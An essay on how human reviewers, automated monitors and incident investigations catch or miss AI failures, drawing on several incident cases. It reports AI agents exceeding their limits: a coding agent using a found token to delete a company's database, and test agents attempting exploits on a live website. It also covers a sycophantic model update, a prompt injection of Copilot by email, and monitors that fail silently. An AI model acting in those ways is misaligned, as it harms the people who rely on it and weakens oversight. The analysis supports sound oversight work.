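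Formal authority to override an AI is of little use if overriding it takes much more work than agreeing. In Sweden, caseworkers had to record a reason for rejecting one kind of programme, and needed a committee's approval to assign someone to it against the algorithm's advice. Suppose an insurer expects reviewers to check 20 claims an hour, or 160 a day, and requires a written explanation that takes 15 minutes each time they override the AI. If the AI gets about three of those 160 claims wrong, a reviewer who corrects two of them spends half an hour on explanations and falls 10 claims behind the quota, while a colleague who approves everything meets it.

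Dropping the explanations would remove this penalty, but useful evidence would be lost. Rambjer could test the caseworkers' predictions only because they had recorded their reasons. The insurer could instead count the time spent on explanations towards the quota and also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals. Reviewers would then sometimes have to explain why they agreed with the system, and those are the cases where a reviewer's failure to read the file is most likely to go unnoticed.

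*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes several ways to test whether approval is more than a formality, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how well they judged a sample of cases. If approval is only a formality, the paper argues, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. A reviewer who approves a 40-page file in five seconds has not read it, but one who takes ten minutes may not have read it either. The paper also recommends seeded errors, which are planted deliberately to measure directly how many the reviewers catch. The insurer should plant them in busy weeks as well as quiet ones and keep the usual quota during the test.

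## What automated monitors miss

Automated monitors do not get tired or fall behind a quota as human reviewers do, but they depend on someone choosing what to measure and where to set the limit. Most of the usual measures come from ordinary online services, where a failure generally means the service has stopped, slowed down or returned an error. An AI system can give wrong answers without doing any of these.

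### A system that answers promptly and wrongly

Suppose that in January the insurer starts to cover burst pipes in garages and sheds. Nobody updates the policy document that its AI system consults, so the system goes on refusing about 50 such claims a week, as it correctly did in December. The model reads the document as well as it ever did, so this is an operational failure. The insurer might have monitors on six signals:

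| Signal | What the monitor measures | What it shows in January |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Whether the system responds to a test request | It responds |
| Speed | Time taken to decide a claim | Two seconds, as usual |
| Error codes | Share of requests that end in a technical error | No change |
| Input drift | Whether new claims resemble earlier ones | Little change |
| Output quality | Errors in a sample of decisions | Slightly more errors, if the checker knows the new policy |
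| Complaints | Calls and letters from policyholders | A few more, from people who know about the new cover |

The first three signals show only that the system is running. During a silent failure, a system can pass every health check and return "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves language models, warns that fault records under-represent such failures because engineers mostly find and fix what their monitors flag. Any count of incidents is likely to have the same bias.

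A monitor for input drift compares new claims with old ones, for example by type and size. It could have caught the flood claims that the insurer's tests never included. But it would miss the change in January, when the correct answers changed and the claims did not. A monitor on the share of claims refused would miss it too, because the system still refuses the same kinds of claim.

Sampling the output is more promising, but small samples are noisy. If the insurer checks 100 random decisions a week and 2% are wrong, it should find two errors on average. An alert set at four or more errors would go off in about one week in seven even if the error rate stayed at 2%, and would fail to go off in 43% of weeks if the rate doubled to 4%. The outdated document raises the rate only to 2.5%, which is even harder to detect. The checker also has to know the right answer, and an automated checker that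 reads the same outdated document would approve every wrong refusal.

The choice of measure matters as much as the size of the sample. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

Complaints can reveal a failure that nobody thought to measure, but only if the people affected realise something is wrong. A policyholder who has not read the new policy will probably accept the refusal. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people, in which case they depend entirely on reports from those affected.

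### Microsoft's record of incidents

Chen and colleagues measured how often people notice a failure before automated monitors do. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative AI cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024, and the same number from its other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
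| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents reported by monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft does not disclose the real durations, but the two averages imply that mitigation took about 72% longer in the generative AI services. (The paper also says "1.83 times longer", which does not match its own averages.)

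Chen and colleagues attribute the high share of human reports partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. The false alarms came mainly from sensitive monitor settings. One monitor, for example, raised an alert whenever more than 4% of calls failed within an hour, and a lower limit would have produced more alerts, both real and false. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview. Much of the gap may therefore exist because the services were new, and a comparison with other new services would have been fairer.

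The researchers also classified a subset of severe incidents by symptom. Degraded performance accounted for 49.8% and failed deployments for 35.7%. The remaining 14.5% were invalid inferences, in which the service returned bad content without an error. Low-quality answers made up 10.7% of the classified incidents, and content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless requests made up 3.8%. Users often reported the invalid inferences. Their true share was probably higher, because the dataset includes only incidents that someone noticed and rated severe.

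Mitigation may have taken longer for several reasons. Every type of fix took longer in the generative AI services, and engineers could use a quick improvised fix in only 22.4% of incidents, compared with 54.7% elsewhere. Diagnosis was also hard because a symptom such as gibberish in a response might come from a faulty chip, a wrong setting, a code bug or a customer's misuse. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of the severe incidents, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' incorrect use 14.1% and operators' errors 12.7%.

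Incidents that monitors reported were easier to handle. About 9.3% of them had to change teams, compared with 14.3% of those reported by people. A monitor's alert often names the failing service and links to a troubleshooting guide, which speeds up the repair. However, monitors may tend to catch simpler faults, which might have been quick to fix whoever reported them.

All the data come from one company, which had unusually good tools for catching faults early. The data also leave out failures that neither a monitor nor a person reported. Monitors caught 61.7% of the recorded incidents, but presumably a smaller share of all failures.

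These figures are old, and later ones are narrower in scope. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examined 156 severe incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. Monitors detected about 74% of them. This does not show that monitoring had improved, because the study covers only severe incidents on a platform where failures tend to be obvious. About 74% of the incidents involved error code 500, meaning the server failed to complete the request.

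### Quality failures that providers' tests missed

Two of the largest AI companies have published accounts of failures in which the service kept running but the answers got worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed:

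- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests looked mainly for help with malicious requests, and also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- A small group of users tried the model, while OpenAI recorded their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.
- Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved.

None of the automated tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Users in the trial seemed to like the model. Only some staff testers objected, saying that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good.

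The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had added to the model's training signals. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter will score well in both training and the trial. The staff testers were the only check that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided, based on user feedback and its own signals, that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI detected the problem quickly, perhaps because the change reached all users at once and was easy to recognise in a conversation.

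Anthropic took weeks to identify three infrastructure bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and make obvious syntax errors in code. The third sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August.

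The company had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It found that these missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first bug was also hard to detect in average scores because it initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, average accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. Some users were still severely affected, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. After an unrelated change on 29 August, the share of affected requests rose to 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

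Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. In March and April 2026, users again noticed a decline first, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the product around the model. One was a decision to have the model reason less by default, which Anthropic reversed after complaints. Another was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which left it with no record of why it was doing things. The bug went undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The third was an instruction to write more briefly, which passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop.

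| Failure | Start | Start of the fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code reasoning less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code losing earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
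| Claude Code instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The later failures suggest that a provider cannot anticipate every measure it will need. They do not prove that the earlier remedies failed, since the 2025 bugs were in the servers and the 2026 changes were in one product. Both companies wrote their own accounts and chose which failures to explain, so outsiders cannot tell how typical these cases are.

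### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Even a monitor that measures the right thing is of little use if staff stop responding to it. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that predicts sepsis. These tools monitor patients rather than AI systems, but staff must likewise sort a few real alerts from many false ones.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, an outside evaluation published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021 found that the model identified only 33% of hospital patients with sepsis and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic had reported better results. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis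 was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

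So the new version is clearly better, but at least 74% of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. Among Microsoft's generative AI monitors, which Chen and colleagues considered immature, 11% of alerts were false. Counting patients also understates the burden on staff, because the sepsis software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly reports that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but that there were about 24 false alerts for every true one when each score was counted separately.

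Wong and colleagues simulated silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate. They recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, since the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. Adoption of the better version has been slow. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

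These studies measured the alerts' accuracy but not how staff responded, so they don't show how many real alerts staff ignored. Better evidence shows that staff can find the volume of alerts intolerable. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, both true and false, in April 2020 because nurses reported that there were too many. This was three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

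### Detecting drift

The rise in alerts at Michigan may have been due to drift, since the model had not been trained on patients with COVID-19. Some of the extra alerts may also have been correct, because many of the new patients were gravely ill. To tell these explanations apart, a hospital must know how many flagged patients developed sepsis, not just how many alerts there were.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model eventually goes out of date because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change. How quickly this happens varies. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found relatively little drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration. It distinguishes this gradual drift from the sudden drift that can come with a pandemic, and calls for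 regular audits with set limits on acceptable drift. A yearly audit would suit gradual drift, but after a sudden change it could leave a hospital using a bad model for months.

Comparing predictions with outcomes to detect drift can mislead when people act on the predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that clinicians treat the patients a model flags, and so prevent some of the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. If treatment keeps 20 of them from becoming ill, the records will show only 20 correct predictions. A monitor would report that the model's accuracy had halved, and a hospital might respond by switching off a tool that worked.

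The error can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered laboratory cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a doubtful case into a recorded one and make the alert seem correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small in their study.

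If the insurer judges refusals by how many policyholders appeal successfully, it will likewise miss people who were wrongly refused and gave up. Someone has to re-examine undisputed refusals to find those errors.

### Testing monitors and finding what they miss

An organisation can test its monitors with seeded errors, just as it can test its reviewers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes doing this in a personal-assistant agent that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks the system had 22 silent failures, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 automated checks, but a person reading the output noticed roughly 70% of the failures. In one failure, an error page got into the agent's stored data, and the agent turned it into a confident report on a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that never happened.

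Wu found that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months and so could never have raised an alert. The remedy was to break the system on purpose and see whether each check detected the fault. This confirms that a check works against a known fault but gives less protection against new ones. In a review of 15 incidents, the existing checks had prevented none, while checks written afterwards would block 87% from happening again. Wu built and ran the system, classified its failures and counted only silent ones, so the 70% is not comparable with Microsoft's 38.3%.

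A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes an attempt to automate the work of the person who reads the output. In a trial run, the monitor could not intervene, and it produced a systematic false alarm that the developers then fixed. It next ran live for 12 days and raised no alerts. The paper does not count this as a success, because the share of correct alerts cannot be calculated when there are none. The monitor also had ten silent failures during development, including a period when it was supposedly active but did nothing, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails evidently applies to AI monitors too.

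AI reviewers can also share the blind spots of the system they check. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent systems write or repair code with security flaws. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the result passed its functional tests but was still insecure, even in systems with an AI reviewer. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. It also confirmed only failures that remained at the end, so it cannot show how many others the reviewers caught.

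Checking a sample of outcomes depends less on guessing the fault in advance, and choosing which decisions to sample can make it more efficient. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,200 of its 10,000 claims each week, including the 50 wrong refusals for garages and sheds. A random sample of 100 from all decisions has about a 40% chance of including any of the 50. A random sample of 100 refusals has about a 99% chance and would include four on average. Either sample takes 25 staff hours a week at 15 minutes per decision, which allows time to consult the current policy. But a sample of refusals would never reveal a wrong payment, and people who receive one rarely complain, so the insurer should also check some payments.

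User complaints reveal faults that no one thought to sample for, but sorting them takes a lot of work. In autumn 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, complained that it had got worse, although the company's main product metrics showed no sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it, and began to sort more than 100 reports a day. A dedicated team spent a working week testing possible explanations.

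They found several small faults but no single large cause. The faults included slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the complaints may have reflected longer conversations or more complicated set-ups, so a rise in complaints is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of how large a fault is.

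Getting better evidence about quality often requires reading what users wrote. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected those users but made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when an organisation replaces names with codes. A complaint channel intrudes less, because users choose which conversations to send. For the insurer, a weekly sample of refusals would show another member of staff up to 100 more people's files, some of them medical. The insurer could reduce the intrusion by showing the checker only the claim, the relevant policy clause and the decision, but the checker would then miss any error that depended on the rest of the file.

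## Investigations of single incidents: how safeguards lapsed

Studies of reviewers and monitors usually count how often one safeguard misses an error. Investigators instead trace one incident from the harm back to its causes, so they can find out how several safeguards lapsed together. How far back they can trace it depends on which records exist and who can compel their release.

### Working back from the harm

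*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for analysing incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through tools such as a browser or a database. Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. In these, the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, makes a poor choice or carries out a good choice badly. The term refers to faults visible in the agent's behaviour, without implying that agents think as people do. Contextual factors lie behind these errors, and include a vague task, a misleading web page or a tool with more power than the task needs. System factors are the furthest from the harm, and include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.

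If the insurer asked an agent to archive old claims and it closed 400 that were still open, an investigator would first find the command that closed them, then read the reasoning the agent recorded beforehand. That reasoning might show that the agent misunderstood the task by taking "old" to mean "opened before January". The investigator would then examine the instruction, which did not define "old", and the agent's account, which had permission to close claims as well as archive them. A manager can write a clearer instruction, but only an administrator can change the account's permissions.

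The model's recorded reasoning is the least reliable of these records. Ezell and colleagues warn that what a model writes before acting does not always match how it arrived at the action. Investigators can therefore rely more on the command log to establish what happened than on the recorded reasoning to establish why.

Without such records, an investigator may be unable to distinguish between causes that need different remedies. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public notices that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

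Records may also be deleted before an investigation begins. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. If the insurer kept logs for 30 days and discovered in April that its system had been wrongly refusing claims since January, it could study the latest refusals but not the first ones. An organisation should therefore keep its logs for longer than its failures are likely to go unnoticed, although longer storage costs more and puts more private data at risk.

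The framework covers the people around the agent in less detail. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme from aviation with four levels of cause: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that precede an unsafe act, and the act itself. The records they list are mostly about the agent and its tools, which correspond to the lower two levels. An investigator of an operational failure also needs records about the upper two levels, some of which the framework leaves out.

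| Question | Records that could answer it | In the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and in what order? | Timed log of inputs, reasoning and actions | Yes |
| Which version ran, and what had changed? | Version number, settings, change log | Yes |
| What was the agent able to do? | Tools, access credentials and their permissions | Yes |
| Could anyone undo the damage? | State of the data before and after, backups, restore tests | Partly |
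| Who was supposed to be watching? | Rotas, leave records, names of deputies | No |
| Did anyone check that they were watching? | Spot checks, training records, workloads | No |

### Uber's test car and its operator

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an automated driving system that was still in development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system went wrong, which made her a human on the loop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its inquiry.

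Its preliminary findings and later documents, as news organisations reported them, give this sequence:

1. About six seconds before the impact, the system detected Herzberg, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California.
2. The system could not settle whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and failed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
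3. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely.
4. Volvo's built-in emergency braking did not step in, because Uber had disabled it.
5. The system gave the operator no warning, because Uber had not designed it to give one.
6. The operator looked up only moments before the impact.

The NTSB found that the driving system had been "operating normally" and had reported no faults, according to Connecticut Public (2018). The crash was therefore partly a design failure, since the system made no allowance for jaywalkers. But Uber was testing the car because it expected to find such flaws, and it relied on the operator to prevent them from hurting anyone. Her attention was the only remaining safeguard because the others were disabled or missing.

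The vehicle's operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface and had not used either of her two phones until she called for help. The Tempe police determined that she had been watching a television show. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An investigator who had only her interview might have concluded that the interface had distracted a careful operator, and recommended improving it.

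The NTSB found that Uber's poor supervision of its operators contributed to the crash. Managers could review operators' behaviour after a trip but rarely did, and the company had stopped sending a second operator in each car. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and its lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes. The ordinary decline in attention over a long watch explains little here, because the operator had been driving for about 19 minutes, by the NTSB's account, and her distraction did not set in gradually.

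Spot checks would have taken little time. If an operator uses a phone on one trip in three, a manager who watches the recording of one randomly chosen trip a week has an 80% chance of seeing it within four weeks. This assumes that the manager acts on what they see and that operators do not learn which trips will be checked.

A second operator is a less certain remedy, because each may rely on the other. An alarm at the first detection would have given the operator about six seconds' warning, but if the system had sounded an alarm for every object it could not classify, she might have learned to ignore it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This supports the view that her inattention mattered, but does not show which of these measures would have kept her attentive.

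### PocketOS and the token that could delete everything

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

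The agent could give that command because it had found a token, a string of characters that software uses like a password. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that it also gave control over the rest of PocketOS's Railway account, including the power to delete stored data. Crane complained that Railway had not warned him of this when he created the token, and said he would never have stored it had he known.

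Railway's backups should have limited the damage, but they belonged to the same storage volume as the database, and the command deleted both. The most recent backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old. The deleted backups could have protected the company if the database had become corrupted, but they were not a separate layer of defence against someone deleting the volume.

Crane's critics argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both claims can be true, because nobody handed the agent the token but PocketOS had stored it where the agent could read it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* puts the start of the failure earlier, when the company let the agent work on its live systems instead of in a test environment.

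Several changes could have broken this chain, but they differ in how much they depend on the agent behaving well:

- A token limited to web addresses could not have deleted the database, whatever the agent tried.
- Backups in a separate account would not have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS would have lost hours or days of data instead of months.
- A test environment would have protected the live data only if it contained no credentials for the live systems.
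- A request for confirmation before deletion would have helped if it went to a person. An agent might simply confirm its own command.

PC Gamer reports that Crane called for stricter confirmations, tokens with narrower permissions, proper backups, simple recovery procedures and agents that follow their safety rules. He had more control over the backups than over the other items. If PocketOS had tested restoring its data every month, it would have discovered that its only separate copy was old.

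Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it answered that it had broken its own rules. This answer, which headlines presented as a confession, is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible admission whether or not those rules played any part in what it did. If reasoning recorded before an action can be unfaithful, an explanation written afterwards deserves even less trust.

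Other parts of the early account need correction. Railway recovered a more recent backup after several days, so PocketOS did not permanently lose three months of data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a database entry with a machine-written summary, lists a "30-hour outage". Crane called his post a 30-hour timeline and wrote it the day after the deletion, so the figure may be the period the post covers rather than the time customers went without service.

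### A Swedish television series without a backup

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start the next month. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary on the Swedish news site Omni, repeated the claim in the headline and reported that many hundreds of days of work had been lost. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown", and its spokesman did not know of any AI involvement.

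TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that no AI was involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could recut the season, but TV4 had to postpone it to 2027 (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

The correction spread unevenly across news outlets. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim that an agent was responsible as disputed on the first day. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported TV4's finding of human error under a headline that attributed the deletion to an agent. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gave TV4's version more prominence.

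On present evidence, this was not an AI incident. TV4 has a reputation to protect, and the press reports give its conclusion without the supporting logs. But its denial was specific and came from its named programme director, while the claim that an agent was involved rests on people whom nobody outside the newspaper can question. "Human error" could include giving an agent too much access, but TV4 also said that AI was not involved at all.

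Whichever account is right, the backup failed. A working one would have limited the loss to an afternoon, whether a person or an agent had made the deletion. A backup that nobody has tried to restore can look like a safeguard until someone needs it. Wu found a similar problem with automated checks that had been running empty commands for months. Mastiff still had the raw footage, which allowed the editors to recover the series but not the months they had spent on it.

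### A manager's medical leave

Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmarks and data on AI, disclosed an incident involving both organisations on 13 November 2026. In an October test, Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into Epoch's live website to find answers that did not exist, and they returned to it even after Trajectory Labs had redirected them to a copy. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three separate events and no access to private data.

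According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely doesn't say which of the three events happened during the leave or who, if anyone, had taken over. The absence may have delayed the company's response rather than caused the first event. Investigators who examined only the software could easily miss this lapse, because the agents' logs wouldn't show that the manager was away.

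Organisations can plan for staff absence even though they cannot predict when a particular person will need medical leave. A manager who is away for 25 of 250 working days leaves one working day in ten without cover unless somebody else takes over. An organisation can name a deputy for each test, or set tests to stop unless someone confirms at the start of each shift that they are on duty. The second measure is stronger because it works even if everyone forgets that the manager is away or the named deputy does not know about the role.

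The copy of the website was a sensible safeguard, but the agents could still reach the original. A network that blocked every outside address would have kept them away regardless of who was at work. Epoch has proposed three minimum standards for companies that run such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. If the company had sought consent, Epoch could also have watched for unusual traffic and would have known whom to call.

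### Who investigates, and what they can find out

The four accounts differ as much in who wrote them as in what happened.

| Incident | Investigator | Access to records | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Public agency with legal powers | Can compel companies and individuals to provide them | No commercial stake |
| PocketOS deletion | Founder of the damaged company | Its own, plus whatever suppliers share | Reputation, and who bears the blame |
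| Television series | Newspaper, then the broadcaster | Unnamed sources for one, an internal inquiry for the other | A striking story for one, reputation for the other |
| Trajectory Labs tests | The tester and the website's owner | Each has its own | Reputation, but each can contradict the other |

Legal powers mattered most when someone had a reason to give an inaccurate account. Investigators of the Uber crash did not have to accept the operator's statement about her phone, and could examine how the company had supervised her. They also had more time than Crane, who published within a day, before he knew that Railway could recover the data. Publishing quickly let other Railway customers check their tokens at once, while companies testing automated cars waited 20 months for the NTSB's full findings. NTSB officials later presented the findings and recommendations from Tempe to a Senate committee,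 but the agency cannot force a company to follow its recommendations.

An investigator's position also influences where the search for causes stops, as Leveson's objection to chains of events would suggest. The NTSB looked beyond the operator to her managers and criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Crane focused more on his suppliers than on why his own company's only separate backup was old. TV4 stopped at human error, without explaining why one person's mistake could destroy a season or why nobody knew that the backup did not work.

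Companies can also invite outsiders to investigate, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The independent evaluator it invited, METR (2026), took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine. The company's internal investigation, its planned remedies and a later break-in to its own systems were out of scope. An invited investigator can therefore see records that the press would never obtain, but cannot examine causes that fall outside the investigation's scope.

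Neely argues that Trajectory Labs and Epoch needed no regulator because each knew that the other would publish. That is an advantage over Crane's position, where a small customer faced two suppliers that held much of the evidence. But it depends on an injured party that notices the harm, understands it and has an audience. Epoch met all three conditions, but a policyholder who is wrongly refused may meet none of them, so the insurer could investigate itself badly without anyone contradicting it.

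### Hindsight and selection

All four accounts begin with something going wrong, which distorts what readers can learn from them. People who know how an event turned out tend to judge it more predictable than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A recording of an operator looking at a phone is plainly a warning after the crash in Tempe, but before the crash it would have been one of many from trips that ended safely, and a manager might reasonably have thought the company had more urgent problems. The PocketOS token likewise stands out among all the credentials a software company stores only because it turned out to be the one that mattered.

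An investigator can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome. If the insurer wants to know whether a reviewer should have spotted a wrong refusal, it can mix that file with 19 similar ones and give them to colleagues who do not know which one caused trouble. If most colleagues also pass the file, the cause was probably the file, the instructions or the time allowed, not a careless reviewer. The same test works for permissions. An engineer asked to pick out the dangerous tokens from a list of 20 may well miss the one that now seems an obvious risk.

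Selection bias is harder to correct, because the cases needed for comparison produce no report. Suppose 10,000 companies use programming agents, and 6,000 of them keep an over-powerful token within the agent's reach. In one year, 12 of the 6,000 lose a database, and the other 5,988 are not harmed by the same lapse. Judging whether the token raises the risk requires knowing how many of the 4,000 companies without one also lose a database. If one does, the risk is eight times higher at companies with the token. If eight do, the risk is 0.2% in both groups, and the token may only have determined how the data was lost. Someone who read only the 12 investigations would find an over-powerful token in every one and could not tell which of these was the case.

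Companies that test AI agents have sometimes been able to examine the harmless cases too. Irregular, which builds security tests, gave a fictional company in one test a name that turned out to match a real web domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the flaw did no harm in the vast majority of runs. Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search for unauthorised access by the company's models found three incidents and missed a fourth, which came to light before a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. Dividing four by 481 million would not give the risk of the underlying lapse, because most of those transcripts may not have involved the same faulty set-up.

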